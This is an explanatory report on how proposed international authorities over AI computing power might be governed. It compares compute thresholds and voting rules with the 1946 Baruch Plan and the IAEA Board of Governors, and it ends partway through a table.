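# Governing bodies and voting rules in proposed international authorities over AI computing power

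## What would an international compute authority decide, and by what kinds of vote?

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes mostly from specialized chips in large data centers. Since 2023, researchers and advocacy groups have drafted treaties and plans under which an international body would own, operate, license or inspect the largest concentrations of these chips. Some drafts would halt work toward superintelligence (AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks), and some would move the most advanced work into a joint laboratory. No state has adopted any of them. Any such body would need members, a voting rule and a way to handle disagreements, and these would determine who could speed up, slow down or stop the building of advanced AI.

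### Why the proposals start from chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI development, data and algorithms. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that a government can keep people from accessing. Large training runs often need thousands of chips in one place, which draw so much power that outsiders can detect the site. Inspectors can also count the chips and work out how many operations they perform. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on.

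The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei supply the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their draft would still monitor every cluster bigger than 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chips usually used as the unit for measuring computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect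 few private individuals. The register would still be long, because Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025.

### Training thresholds, and why they need revising

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, above which a rule applies to a training run. Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Compute is a usable stand-in because more of it tends to produce more capable models, and greater capability can bring greater risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

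Scher and colleagues propose two main thresholds. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one, so the limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training. Some existing models already exceed the upper threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train.

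Other drafters chose very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them name a figure, and their outright bans start at points from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues found a 2023 proposal with a threshold as low as 10²¹. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵, but crossing it only puts a model in the "systemic risk" category.

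Any fixed compute threshold allows more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall about threefold annually. At that rate, after four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took about 8×10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

*The Closing Window* (2026) states that thresholds work only if dangerous models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many small sites, threatens the first condition. An authority could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would require more intrusive tracking. Inference, the computation a finished model performs when someone uses it, threatens the second condition. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in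 another that computes more when used, and no existing threshold regime imposes any duty on inference.

Someone has to keep updating the compute threshold, and researchers disagree about how often. Among those whom Scholefield and colleagues review, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revisit it as often as every couple of months, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have states meet at least once a year. A large board that acts only by unanimous agreement would probably struggle to keep up with the faster schedule.

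### Holding compute and overseeing it

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the jobs an international AI body might do into two groups. The first is research and development, including safety research and building frontier systems. The second is rules and enforcement, including monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as compute. Proposed compute authorities fall into much the same two groups.

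Some proposed authorities would own or operate the chips themselves, or run a joint laboratory. The closest precedent is the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have held dangerous technology itself. Others would oversee compute that companies and states own, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities that belong to others. The draft by Scher and colleagues takes this second approach. Large data centers would stay where they are and remain in private hands, but they would be monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely.

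A treaty can set up both a regulator and a joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and not even the laboratory could exceed 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. The advocacy group ControlAI also paired a regulator with a joint laboratory in its 2024 plan.

Deadlock holds back AI development when an authority owns the chips, because they sit idle until it decides who may use them. If the authority only oversees chips that others own, they keep running during a deadlock unless the treaty requires their owners to get permission first.

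Either kind would have to make most of the same decisions:

- changing a training threshold
- approving a particular training run
- ordering an inspection
- allocating chips, or approving their transfer
- finding that a state has broken the rules
- appointing the director
- setting the budget
- amending the treaty

Allocation would matter most for a body that holds compute. Sastry and colleagues list several aims that allocation could serve, including favoring beneficial research, spreading AI development across countries and changing the overall pace of progress. These aims can conflict. For example, slowing progress would mean leaving chips idle that the board could hand out to widen access.

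### Organs and voting rules

International organizations usually share such decisions among three organs, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, every member state has one vote in a plenary, which adopts the budget, elects the governing board and appoints the director-general on the board's recommendation. The board consists of 41 states serving two-year terms, and it supervises the staff and handles suspected violations between plenary meetings. Seats are divided by region, and some in each region go as a rule to the states with the largest chemical industries. The secretariat, made up of the director-general, inspectors and other staff, carries out inspections and may not take instructions from any government.

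The IAEA's Board of Governors is another such board. Scher and colleagues propose a board and a secretariat but no plenary. States not on the board would attend a review conference every three years, and the board could invite some of them to its debates.

To compare voting rules, suppose a board of five states, A to E, is voting on whether to lower a training threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP. A, B and C vote in favor, D abstains and E votes against.

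| Rule | What the motion needs | Result | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all members | 3 of 5 in favor | Passes | Any three states |
| Two thirds of members present and voting | Two thirds of the yes and no votes | Passes, 3 to 1 | Any two, if all five vote |
| Two thirds of all members | 4 of 5 in favor | Fails | Any two |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails | Any one |
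| Simple majority, with a veto for E | 3 of 5 in favor and E not opposed | Fails | E alone, or any three |
| Weighted votes (E has 40, the others 15 each), two thirds of all votes | 67 of 100 votes | Fails, with 45 | E alone, or any three of the others |

The last column gives the blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a decision. A qualified majority is any required share above one half, such as two-thirds. Under consensus, any single member can block a decision.

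The rules in the second and third rows differ only in how they treat D's abstention. A count of members present and voting leaves out a state that abstains, while in a count of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both rules. Its plenary first seeks consensus. If that fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours while members keep trying, after which two thirds of those present and voting can decide. The board needs two thirds of all its members, which is 28 of 41, however many attend.

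Formal votes may be rare. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the council has generally worked by consensus in practice. The written voting rule still matters, because a lone objector that knows the others can outvote it has a reason to bargain that it would lack if the rule required consensus.

### What happens when the board cannot agree

Each of these rules also has a default, which is the outcome that stands if the board reaches no decision. In the five-state example, the default is the existing threshold of 10²⁵. If the rule requires two thirds of all members, the motion fails and the threshold stays where E wants it, even though no other state voted with E.

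Now suppose the treaty automatically lowers the threshold to 10²⁴ at the end of the year unless two thirds of all members vote to keep it at 10²⁵. The five governments' preferences haven't changed. Only E wants to keep the higher figure, so the threshold drops. Any two states that preferred the lower figure could now secure it by withholding their votes, so a supermajority requirement protects whichever side the default favors.

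Existing arms-control treaties set opposite defaults for whether an inspection goes ahead. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state may demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the board, 31 of 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in that decision.

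The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which has not entered into force, starts from the opposite default. An inspection needs at least 30 yes votes on a 51-member board within 96 hours of the request. The inspectors file a progress report within 25 days of approval, then continue unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop them. If 29 members favored inspecting and 22 opposed it, the board could not start an inspection, but it also could not stop one already under way. Drilling needs a new majority in favor, so the drafters evidently chose the default for each step according to how intrusive it was.

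Scher and colleagues cover nearly all the listed decisions. The board they propose, the Executive Council, would start with two members, the United States and China.

| Decision | Who decides in the draft by Scher and colleagues | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a threshold | The secretariat, subject to a veto by any board member; in urgent cases the director-general alone | The old threshold stays, or returns after 30 days |
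| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | The run does not start |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | The board, by consensus | No inspection |
| Transferring chips or chipmaking equipment | The secretariat for chips; the board, by consensus, for equipment | The draft presumes approval for chips between members; equipment stays put |
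| Finding a violation | The board | No finding |
| Appointing the director-general | The board, for four years, renewable once | No appointment, and no rule for a stand-in |
| Setting the budget | The board, whose members pay for it | No budget, and no rule for extending the last one |
| Amending the treaty | The board, by consensus; other states may only recommend | The text stands |

A deadlocked vote stops training runs, which favors caution, but it also stops inspections, which favors whoever is under suspicion. The draft has no equivalent of the chemical-weapons rule that keeps the accused state out of the decision.

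The consensus rule is harder to judge when it applies to thresholds. Scher and colleagues regard it as a safeguard against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and it would work as one. But it would also let a single member block the tightening of a limit that has become too loose, as any fixed limit will while algorithms improve. To slow that improvement, they would ban most research into better algorithms, though they concede that some progress may continue despite the ban. The director-general could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but a single objection on the board would restore the old threshold after thirty days.

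The most dangerous deadlock could be one over whether a state has committed a violation. Unless the board finds a violation, it cannot call for sanctions or require a state to give up hardware. But a separate article lets any member state with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence take "protective actions" on its own, including military strikes as a last resort. The board reviews these actions afterwards.

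## How was the atomic authority proposed in 1946 to be governed?

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The United States, then the only country with such weapons, proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the dangerous materials and run the dangerous plants itself.

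*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the first version of the proposal in March. David Lilienthal chaired the group of five consultants who wrote it, and Dean Acheson chaired the State Department committee they worked for, so historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Bernard Baruch, the American member of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), on 14 June. The Commission's majority gave its own conclusions at the end of the year in the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), and two more reports followed in 1947 and 1948.

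All these drafters wrote at length about what the authority would do, but very little about who would sit on its board and almost nothing about how the board would vote.

### What the authority would own, run, license and inspect

Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve the same steps until near the end. If nations ran the plants, inspectors would have to determine the purpose of each lawful operation, which Barnard and colleagues thought hopeless. They proposed making these operations unlawful for everyone but the authority. Any uranium mine or separation plant that anyone else owned would then be a violation, whatever the owner intended.

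The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also build and operate the plants that produced bomb-usable material, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under license. They would submit their designs for approval and lease fuel that the authority had "denatured", meaning treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. The authority's engineers would inspect these facilities during visits to give advice. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in.

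Baruch kept nearly all of this, but the Commission loosened it somewhat. In December it found that the agency did not need to own mines or ore still in the ground, and that licensing with periodic inspection would be enough for small research reactors. It still wanted the agency itself to manage the plants that extracted or prepared concentrated nuclear fuel.

The planners expected the line between dangerous and safe activities to move as the science advanced. Barnard and colleagues foresaw that some changes would need approval from national governments, some would go to a UN organ, and the authority's own officials could make the rest, but they did not specify which changes belonged in which group. An American memorandum of 5 July 1946 would have let the authority redraw the line from time to time. Whoever held that power could close a country's reactors by reclassifying them, and the memorandum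 did not identify the organ or official who would hold it.

### A governing board with nothing written under it

The consultants thought it premature to settle the authority's organization in March, because it had to be worked out in international discussion. They wrote that the authority might be a UN commission or an international corporation. They were firmer that it should recruit its staff internationally and give much weight to geographical and national distribution. They also wanted some UN organ, "perhaps the Security Council itself", to oversee the authority much as committees of the US Congress oversee American agencies. Those committees examine budgets and investigate conduct but do not run the agencies day to day.

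Baruch left the authority's functions, powers and limitations to a charter that the nations would write later. His speech does not mention a board. In its one sentence on staffing, he said the authority should recruit people for proven competence and, as far as possible, internationally.

The American delegation came closest to drafting a constitution on 2 July, in a memorandum to a subcommittee of six states. Every state that signed the treaty would be a member of the authority, which would function continuously. The entry for "Governing board" consisted only of six headings: composition and qualifications, method of nomination and selection, terms of office, voting procedure, powers and duties, and compensation. Ten days later Herbert Evatt, the Australian minister who chaired the subcommittee, reported that the authority's voting procedures were among the difficult questions delegates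 still had to face.

In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission still listed the proposed agency's organization, financing and staffing as questions for further study.

| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June | American memoranda, July | Commission, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Not described | Not described | Headings only | Left for later study |
| Voting | Not described | Not described | Heading only | No state may veto the agency's work; required majority not given |
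| Staff | International, weighted by geography and nationality | Competent, international so far as possible | "Highest character and ability" | Left for later study |
| Relation to the Security Council | A UN organ, perhaps the Council, oversees the authority | No veto over punishment | Serious violations go to the Council | Agency sits within the UN and reports serious violations to the Council, the Assembly and the treaty's members |

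The second report, in September 1947, dealt mainly with what the agency would do at mines, plants and reactors. In the third, in May 1948, the Commission declared a deadlock. Any account of how the 1946 authority would have voted is a reconstruction, because the deadlock ended the Commission's work before it had decided how many seats the board would have, who would fill them, whether each state would have one vote, what share of votes a decision would need, or what would happen if the board could not agree.

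### Punishment in the Security Council and votes on the board

The Baruch Plan raised two separate questions about the veto, which many accounts combine by describing it as a plan to abolish the veto. The first was whether a country could veto punishment. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) objects. The second was whether a country could veto the authority's ordinary decisions, such as refusing a license, choosing which mine to work or sending inspectors to a refinery.

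Baruch addressed only the first. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the Commission, adding that the veto concerned him only as it affected this problem. His reason was that once the authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offenses, including seizing a plant and willfully interfering with the authority's work. This would leave less to vote on after a violation, though someone would still have to find that one had occurred.

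Evatt saw two ways in which a great power could escape the authority's rules. The treaty could openly exempt it, which most nations would never accept. Or the nations could let the Security Council run the system, where each permanent member could use its existing veto to shield itself or a friend. He concluded that the authority's own procedure could not include a veto of any kind.

He also had a legal argument for keeping the two bodies apart. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), he pointed out that a subsidiary organ can have no more power than its parent. The Security Council deals with threats to peace and with aggression, and has no authority over matters such as the industrial use of reactors. An agency under it could not have regulated an atomic industry, so the agency needed its own treaty. France also wanted a separate authority, but one that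 reported to the Security Council and left all decisions about peace and security to it.

In December the Mexican delegate proposed adding Evatt's principle to the Commission's recommendations. Under the Mexican text, the rule of unanimity among the permanent members would not apply to the agency's work, and no government could obstruct control or inspection by veto "or otherwise". The committee drafting the report could not agree on this passage or on a similar one about punishment, and recorded the disagreement in its covering letter, but both passages went into the final report.

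By the end of 1946 the majority had answered part of the second question by agreeing that no single state could block the agency. This ruled out consensus but left open how many votes a decision would need. On a board of twelve, a rule requiring seven votes and a rule requiring eleven would both have satisfied the Mexican text, but they would have created very different authorities.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the fear of a fixed majority

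Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered Baruch on 19 June with a proposal for an agreement. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in a telegram that it would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons". The Soviet draft also gave states three months to destroy their existing weapons, and international control could follow. In the subcommittee's July talks, the Soviet representative suggested that the authority might need no enforcement powers because the Security Council could take any action required. This would have let the Soviet Union keep its veto over punishment.

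The two sides disagreed most about the order of steps. Baruch had already argued that nobody would trust a promise alone not to make or use the bomb. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a system of control was working. Most of the subcommittee agreed with him. Evatt added that a ban without inspection would for the moment bind only the United States, because no other state had anything to give up. The American plan looked just as one-sided to the Soviet Union, which would have to open its territory to surveys and inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

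In March 1947 Gromyko made the objection about voting explicit. He told the Security Council that the control body would have a majority that might take one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) presents majority voting as part of the plan, with the majority clearly belonging to the United States, but no such rule appears in Baruch's speech or in the July memoranda. The Commission, however, decided everything by a majority of its members, and the Soviet delegation could see there how majority rule worked in practice.

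The Commission consisted of Canada and the eleven members of the Security Council, which in 1946 were Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Motions passed with seven votes, and the Soviet Union could usually rely on only two, its own and Poland's. A threshold of two thirds (eight votes) or three quarters (nine) would hardly have helped it, because the American plan had ten supporters. The Soviet Union and Poland could have blocked a decision together only if the rule had required at least eleven of the twelve votes.

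Gromyko's arithmetic was therefore correct, although no one had written the rule he objected to. The American memoranda offered some other protection against an overbearing authority. Its powers would not be "absolute, unlimited and free from review", though the delegation had not yet proposed who would review them. The treaty would specify which of its decisions were final. The authority would report often to the UN and to member states, whose accredited representatives could inspect its plants and records. These provisions might have exposed an unfair decision, but they would not have let an outvoted state stop it.

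A better voting rule might not have changed the outcome. According to the document collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the Soviet position at the UN closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. If they did not, no voting rule would have been enough to secure one. Nor would a voting rule have settled the dispute over sequence.

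### The votes, 1946 to 1948

| Date | Body | Motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 1946 | General Assembly | Principles for reducing armaments, including international control of atomic energy | Unanimous |
| 30 December 1946 | Commission | Adopt the first report | 10–0; Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| 11 September 1947 | Commission | Adopt the second report | 10–1; Soviet Union against, Poland abstained |
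| 17 May 1948 | Commission | Adopt the third report | 9–2; Soviet Union and Ukraine against |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approve the three reports | 9–2; failed because of the Soviet veto |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Send the reports to the General Assembly | 9–0; Soviet Union and Ukraine abstained |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approve the majority's plan | 40–6, with 4 abstentions |

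The Commission's membership followed the Security Council's and changed each January. By 1948 Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, had taken Poland's place. Canada had won a Council seat, which left the Commission with eleven members.

The United States and the Soviet Union could both vote for the unanimous resolution of December 1946 without giving up anything. It placed the control system "within the framework of the Security Council", as the Soviet Union wanted, but had the system's organs draw their powers from a separate treaty, as the United States wanted. When the Commission turned to the details two weeks later, the Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft report.

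The Security Council's second vote in June 1948, which the US State Department also records as 9–0, in effect bypassed the veto that had just defeated the first. In November, 40 of the UN's 58 members backed the plan, enough to pass it even under a rule requiring two thirds of all members.

But none of these votes could create the authority, which needed a treaty. The Commission had recommended that the treaty take effect only after the states necessary to its success had ratified it, and the Soviet Union was plainly one of them. The majority could deny the Soviet Union a veto inside the authority but could not make it join, and the plan was pointless without Soviet participation.

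### What an AI authority could borrow

The 1946 plan is a fair precedent for a single lawful operator, though an untested one, because the authority never ran a plant. Proposals for a joint laboratory that alone may train the largest models use the same logic, since any other training run of that size would be a violation whatever its purpose. The logic is weaker for chips than for uranium. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so a mine in the wrong hands was a clear sign of danger. A data center full of AI chips is an ordinary business asset, so inspectors would have to learn what it was computing.

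The movable line between dangerous and safe atomic activities is much like an AI training threshold that needs repeated revision. The Americans would have let the authority redraw the line. Scher and colleagues would have their secretariat revise the threshold but let any board member veto the change. The 1946 plan supports delegating such decisions to a technical body, but it does not help with the harder question of how many states should be able to overrule that body.

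Drafters have paid less attention to the Commission's recommendation on timing. The plan would have come into force in stages, and the Commission would have decided when each stage was complete. If the Commission had kept its voting rules, seven of its twelve member states could have decided, over American objections, when the United States had to take the next step toward giving up its bombs. A treaty under which the leading AI states hand over chips or models in stages would also need someone to decide when each stage was complete, and those states might be less willing to accept majority rule when it applied to them.

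Two smaller provisions would transfer easily to an AI authority. The first let member states inspect the authority's own plants and records, which would matter a good deal for a body holding the world's largest stock of AI chips. The second, proposed by the consultants, would send disputed inspections to a court rather than to a board on which the suspected state might sit. However, inspectors would have to stay out until the court acted and the government agreed, which is the opposite of the chemical-weapons rule for challenge inspections.

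The ban on vetoes is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the Soviet Union, whose agreement the plan most needed, never endorsed it, although ten of twelve governments did. The 1946 papers list the makeup of a board and its voting rules only as headings. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957 with much weaker powers, had to work out the details.

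## How does the IAEA Board of Governors choose its members and vote?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, contains the rules on seats and votes that the 1946 plan lacked. The agency had 181 members in December 2025, according to ABC 17 News, and they all meet once a year in the General Conference. A 35-member Board of Governors, which meets about five times a year, runs the agency between those conferences.

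Negotiators argued about the makeup of the board from the start. A 1955 American draft divided the seats into three categories, and Israel replied that no other major international organization used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body. Mayhew recounts this exchange in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), a history based on the agency's archives. The final method has two categories but is still fairly complicated.

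### Designated and elected seats

Article VI of the Statute fills the board in four steps:

1. The outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing raw materials such as uranium.
2. The outgoing board then checks eight geographical areas. If an area has none of the ten, the board also designates the most advanced member there.
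3. The General Conference elects 20 members, with a fixed number for every area except North America.
4. The General Conference elects two more members to "floating" seats, each of which is open to three areas.

Designated members serve for one year, and the board can designate them again any number of times. Elected members serve for two years and cannot win the same kind of seat for the next term.

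The board's 35 members are the ten leading states, 22 elected states and one state from each of the three areas that currently have no state among the ten. Article VI does not state this total. The table shows the 2025–26 board, based on the membership in Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025).

| Area | Designated members, 2025–26 | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
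| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
| Floating | – | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

The second step helps states that would not rank among the world's most advanced in nuclear technology. Australia, for example, has no nuclear power stations, but to qualify it only has to be more advanced than the other members in South East Asia and the Pacific.

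### Who stays and who rotates

Japan held a designated seat on the first board in 1957 and still held one in 2025–26. The board, which includes Japan, decides each year whether to designate it again.

States in each area usually agree whose turn it is for an elected seat before the General Conference votes. The Philippines won the Far East's elected seat in September 2025. It must leave in 2027 and cannot return to that category of seat until at least 2029, and by then other states in the area will want their turn. Pakistan calculated in 1977 that the average interval between turns was over nine years in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia, and under six years elsewhere.

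Argentina and Brazil get around the limit on elected terms by swapping between an elected seat and Latin America's designated seat. The ban on consecutive terms applies only to elected seats, so both countries can stay on the board indefinitely. Brazil held the designated seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and each time the other country held an elected seat. In 2025–26, Brazil was the designated member and Argentina was serving an elected term that had begun in 2024. When that term ended in September 2026, the General Conference elected Brazil, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), which presumably left the designated seat for Argentina.

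Members have long described the designated seats as effectively permanent. In 1969 an American delegate called their holders "11 de facto permanent members". Since 2015 Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" that most states can never join.

The criteria for designating board members do not include a state's conduct. When the board made its designations for 2026–27 in June 2026, the European Union objected to Russia's presence because of Russia's violations of another member's sovereignty, but EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) acknowledged that the decision followed Article VI. To remove a designated state for its behavior, members would have to use a different article, under which two thirds of the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator of the Statute if the board recommends it.

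### One vote each

Each of the 35 members has one vote, and designated members have no veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but the amount of the budget needs two thirds. The board can add other matters to the two-thirds list by a simple majority, which could make decisions harder for later boards.

The board can act only if two thirds of its members, or 24 states, attend. States that abstain still count toward this quorum, so if 24 attended and ten abstained, a motion could pass by eight votes to six.

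If all 35 members vote, 12 can block a budget. In 2025–26, the eight Western European members, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 12 votes. When Spain proposed a larger board in the 1980s, Belgium supported the plan partly because it kept the "blocking third". Belgium thought no revision had any chance without it.

The board usually tries to reach consensus, although the Statute does not mention it. The chair consults members in private until there is a text that nobody will oppose, and the board then adopts it without a vote. In 1984 members agreed to create a seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion". Consensus is much harder to reach when one group would lose from the decision. From 1969 to 1970 the board and a special committee held nine meetings on enlargement without agreeing on a text, so the board sent five rival proposals to the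 General Conference, which settled the matter by a vote of 54 to 9 with 13 abstentions.

### The votes on Iran

The board has repeatedly had to hold open votes on Iran's nuclear program. On 12 June 2025 it found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its obligations because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. In November 2025 the board passed another resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, pressing Iran for information about its enriched uranium and the bombed sites.

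In a third resolution, in June 2026, the board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Israel National News' *IAEA board approves resolution demanding access to Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026) reported that the United States backed the text. The resolution did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). The board made that referral on 9 September 2026. Diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gave the result as 23 in favor, 3 against (Russia, China and Niger) and 8 abstentions. Iran's mission complained that the board had again adopted a political resolution "nonconsensually".

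A government that abstains to avoid taking sides makes a resolution easier to pass than if it had voted no, because abstentions don't count when calculating the majority. In the September vote, only 26 states voted yes or no, so 14 yes votes would have been enough. If the eight abstaining states had voted no, the resolution would have needed 18, and it would still have passed.

Other voting rules would have changed some of these outcomes:

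| Rule | Non-compliance finding, June 2025 (19–3–11) | Report to the Security Council, September 2026 (23–3–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those present and voting (the actual rule) | Needs 12; passes | Needs 14; passes |
| Two thirds of those present and voting | Needs 15; passes | Needs 18; passes |
| Majority of all 35 members | Needs 18; passes | Needs 18; passes |
| Two thirds of all 35 members | Needs 24; fails | Needs 24; fails by one vote |
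| Consensus | Fails | Fails |

The chemical-weapons board uses the fourth rule, which requires two thirds of all members, for its decisions. Under that rule, the IAEA board could not have found Iran in violation in 2025 or reported it in 2026, although only three states opposed each step. A compute authority that copied the IAEA's seats but adopted this rule would have much weaker enforcement than the IAEA.

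The Statute also does not bar a board member from voting on its own case. This did not arise with Iran, which was not on the board in 2025–26, but it would matter for a compute authority if the states most likely to be suspected of violations had permanent seats.

### What the board, the director-general and the Security Council each decide

The Statute gives most powers to the board, which approves nuclear projects that members want help with, decides how to use materials that members supply, and proposes the budget. The General Conference can approve the budget or return it with recommendations, but cannot rewrite it. The board also appoints the director-general for four years, with the conference's approval.

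The director-general appoints and organizes the staff and prepares the first draft of the budget. Neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from a government. Otherwise, the Statute places the director-general "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the board. Scher and colleagues would give the head of their proposed AI agency far more freedom, as that person could lower a training threshold alone in an emergency.

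Under the Statute, inspectors report suspected violations to the director-general, who must pass the reports to the board. If the board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

Under the Statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance, but the report is not automatic and has no deadline. The board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but took 15 months and a further resolution to report it. To ensure prompt reporting, a treaty would need a deadline or a rule that the finding itself counts as the report.

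If the state does not correct the violation, the board can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties may hurt a country that relies on the agency for help, but they have little effect on one that built its own enrichment plants. After the strikes in 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and the agency could not force Iran to admit them.

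Stronger penalties depend on the Security Council, where Russia and China each have a veto. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions when it refused. Neither country vetoed those measures, but in 2026 both voted against the board's referral of Iran. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely for that reason. In 1946, Baruch had wanted to rule out this kind of veto over punishment.

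### How the board grew from 23 to 35

The Statute has always allowed a larger board, but only by amendment. Two thirds of those present and voting at the General Conference must approve an amendment, and two thirds of all member states must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. The amendment then binds every member, including those that opposed it, though any of them may leave the agency.

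Members have completed this amendment process three times. The first board had 23 seats, and African and Middle Eastern states did not get an elected seat they believed they had been promised. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to address this, then declined at the same session to elect an African candidate. The board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without votes, which some members called "second-class membership". The amendment took effect in 1963.

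Cold War politics complicated the talks. The Soviet Union complained in 1961 that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority", much as Gromyko had complained about the proposed atomic authority in 1947. It wanted equal thirds for socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but the other members did not take up the idea.

The second enlargement followed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency many more states to inspect. Pakistan suggested permanent seats for the nuclear-weapon states, and Belgium wanted to base seats partly on installed nuclear generating capacity. The plan chosen in 1970 raised the number of leading states with designated seats from five to nine and brought the board to 34 seats in 1973. The third amendment added a tenth designated seat so that China could have one. China took the seat in 1984, but the amendment came into force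 only in 1989, according to a leaflet by the IAEA's lawyers.

Membership of the agency grew faster than the board. The first three rows below use figures that Egypt gave the board in 1983.

| Year | Board seats | Member states | Share of members on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
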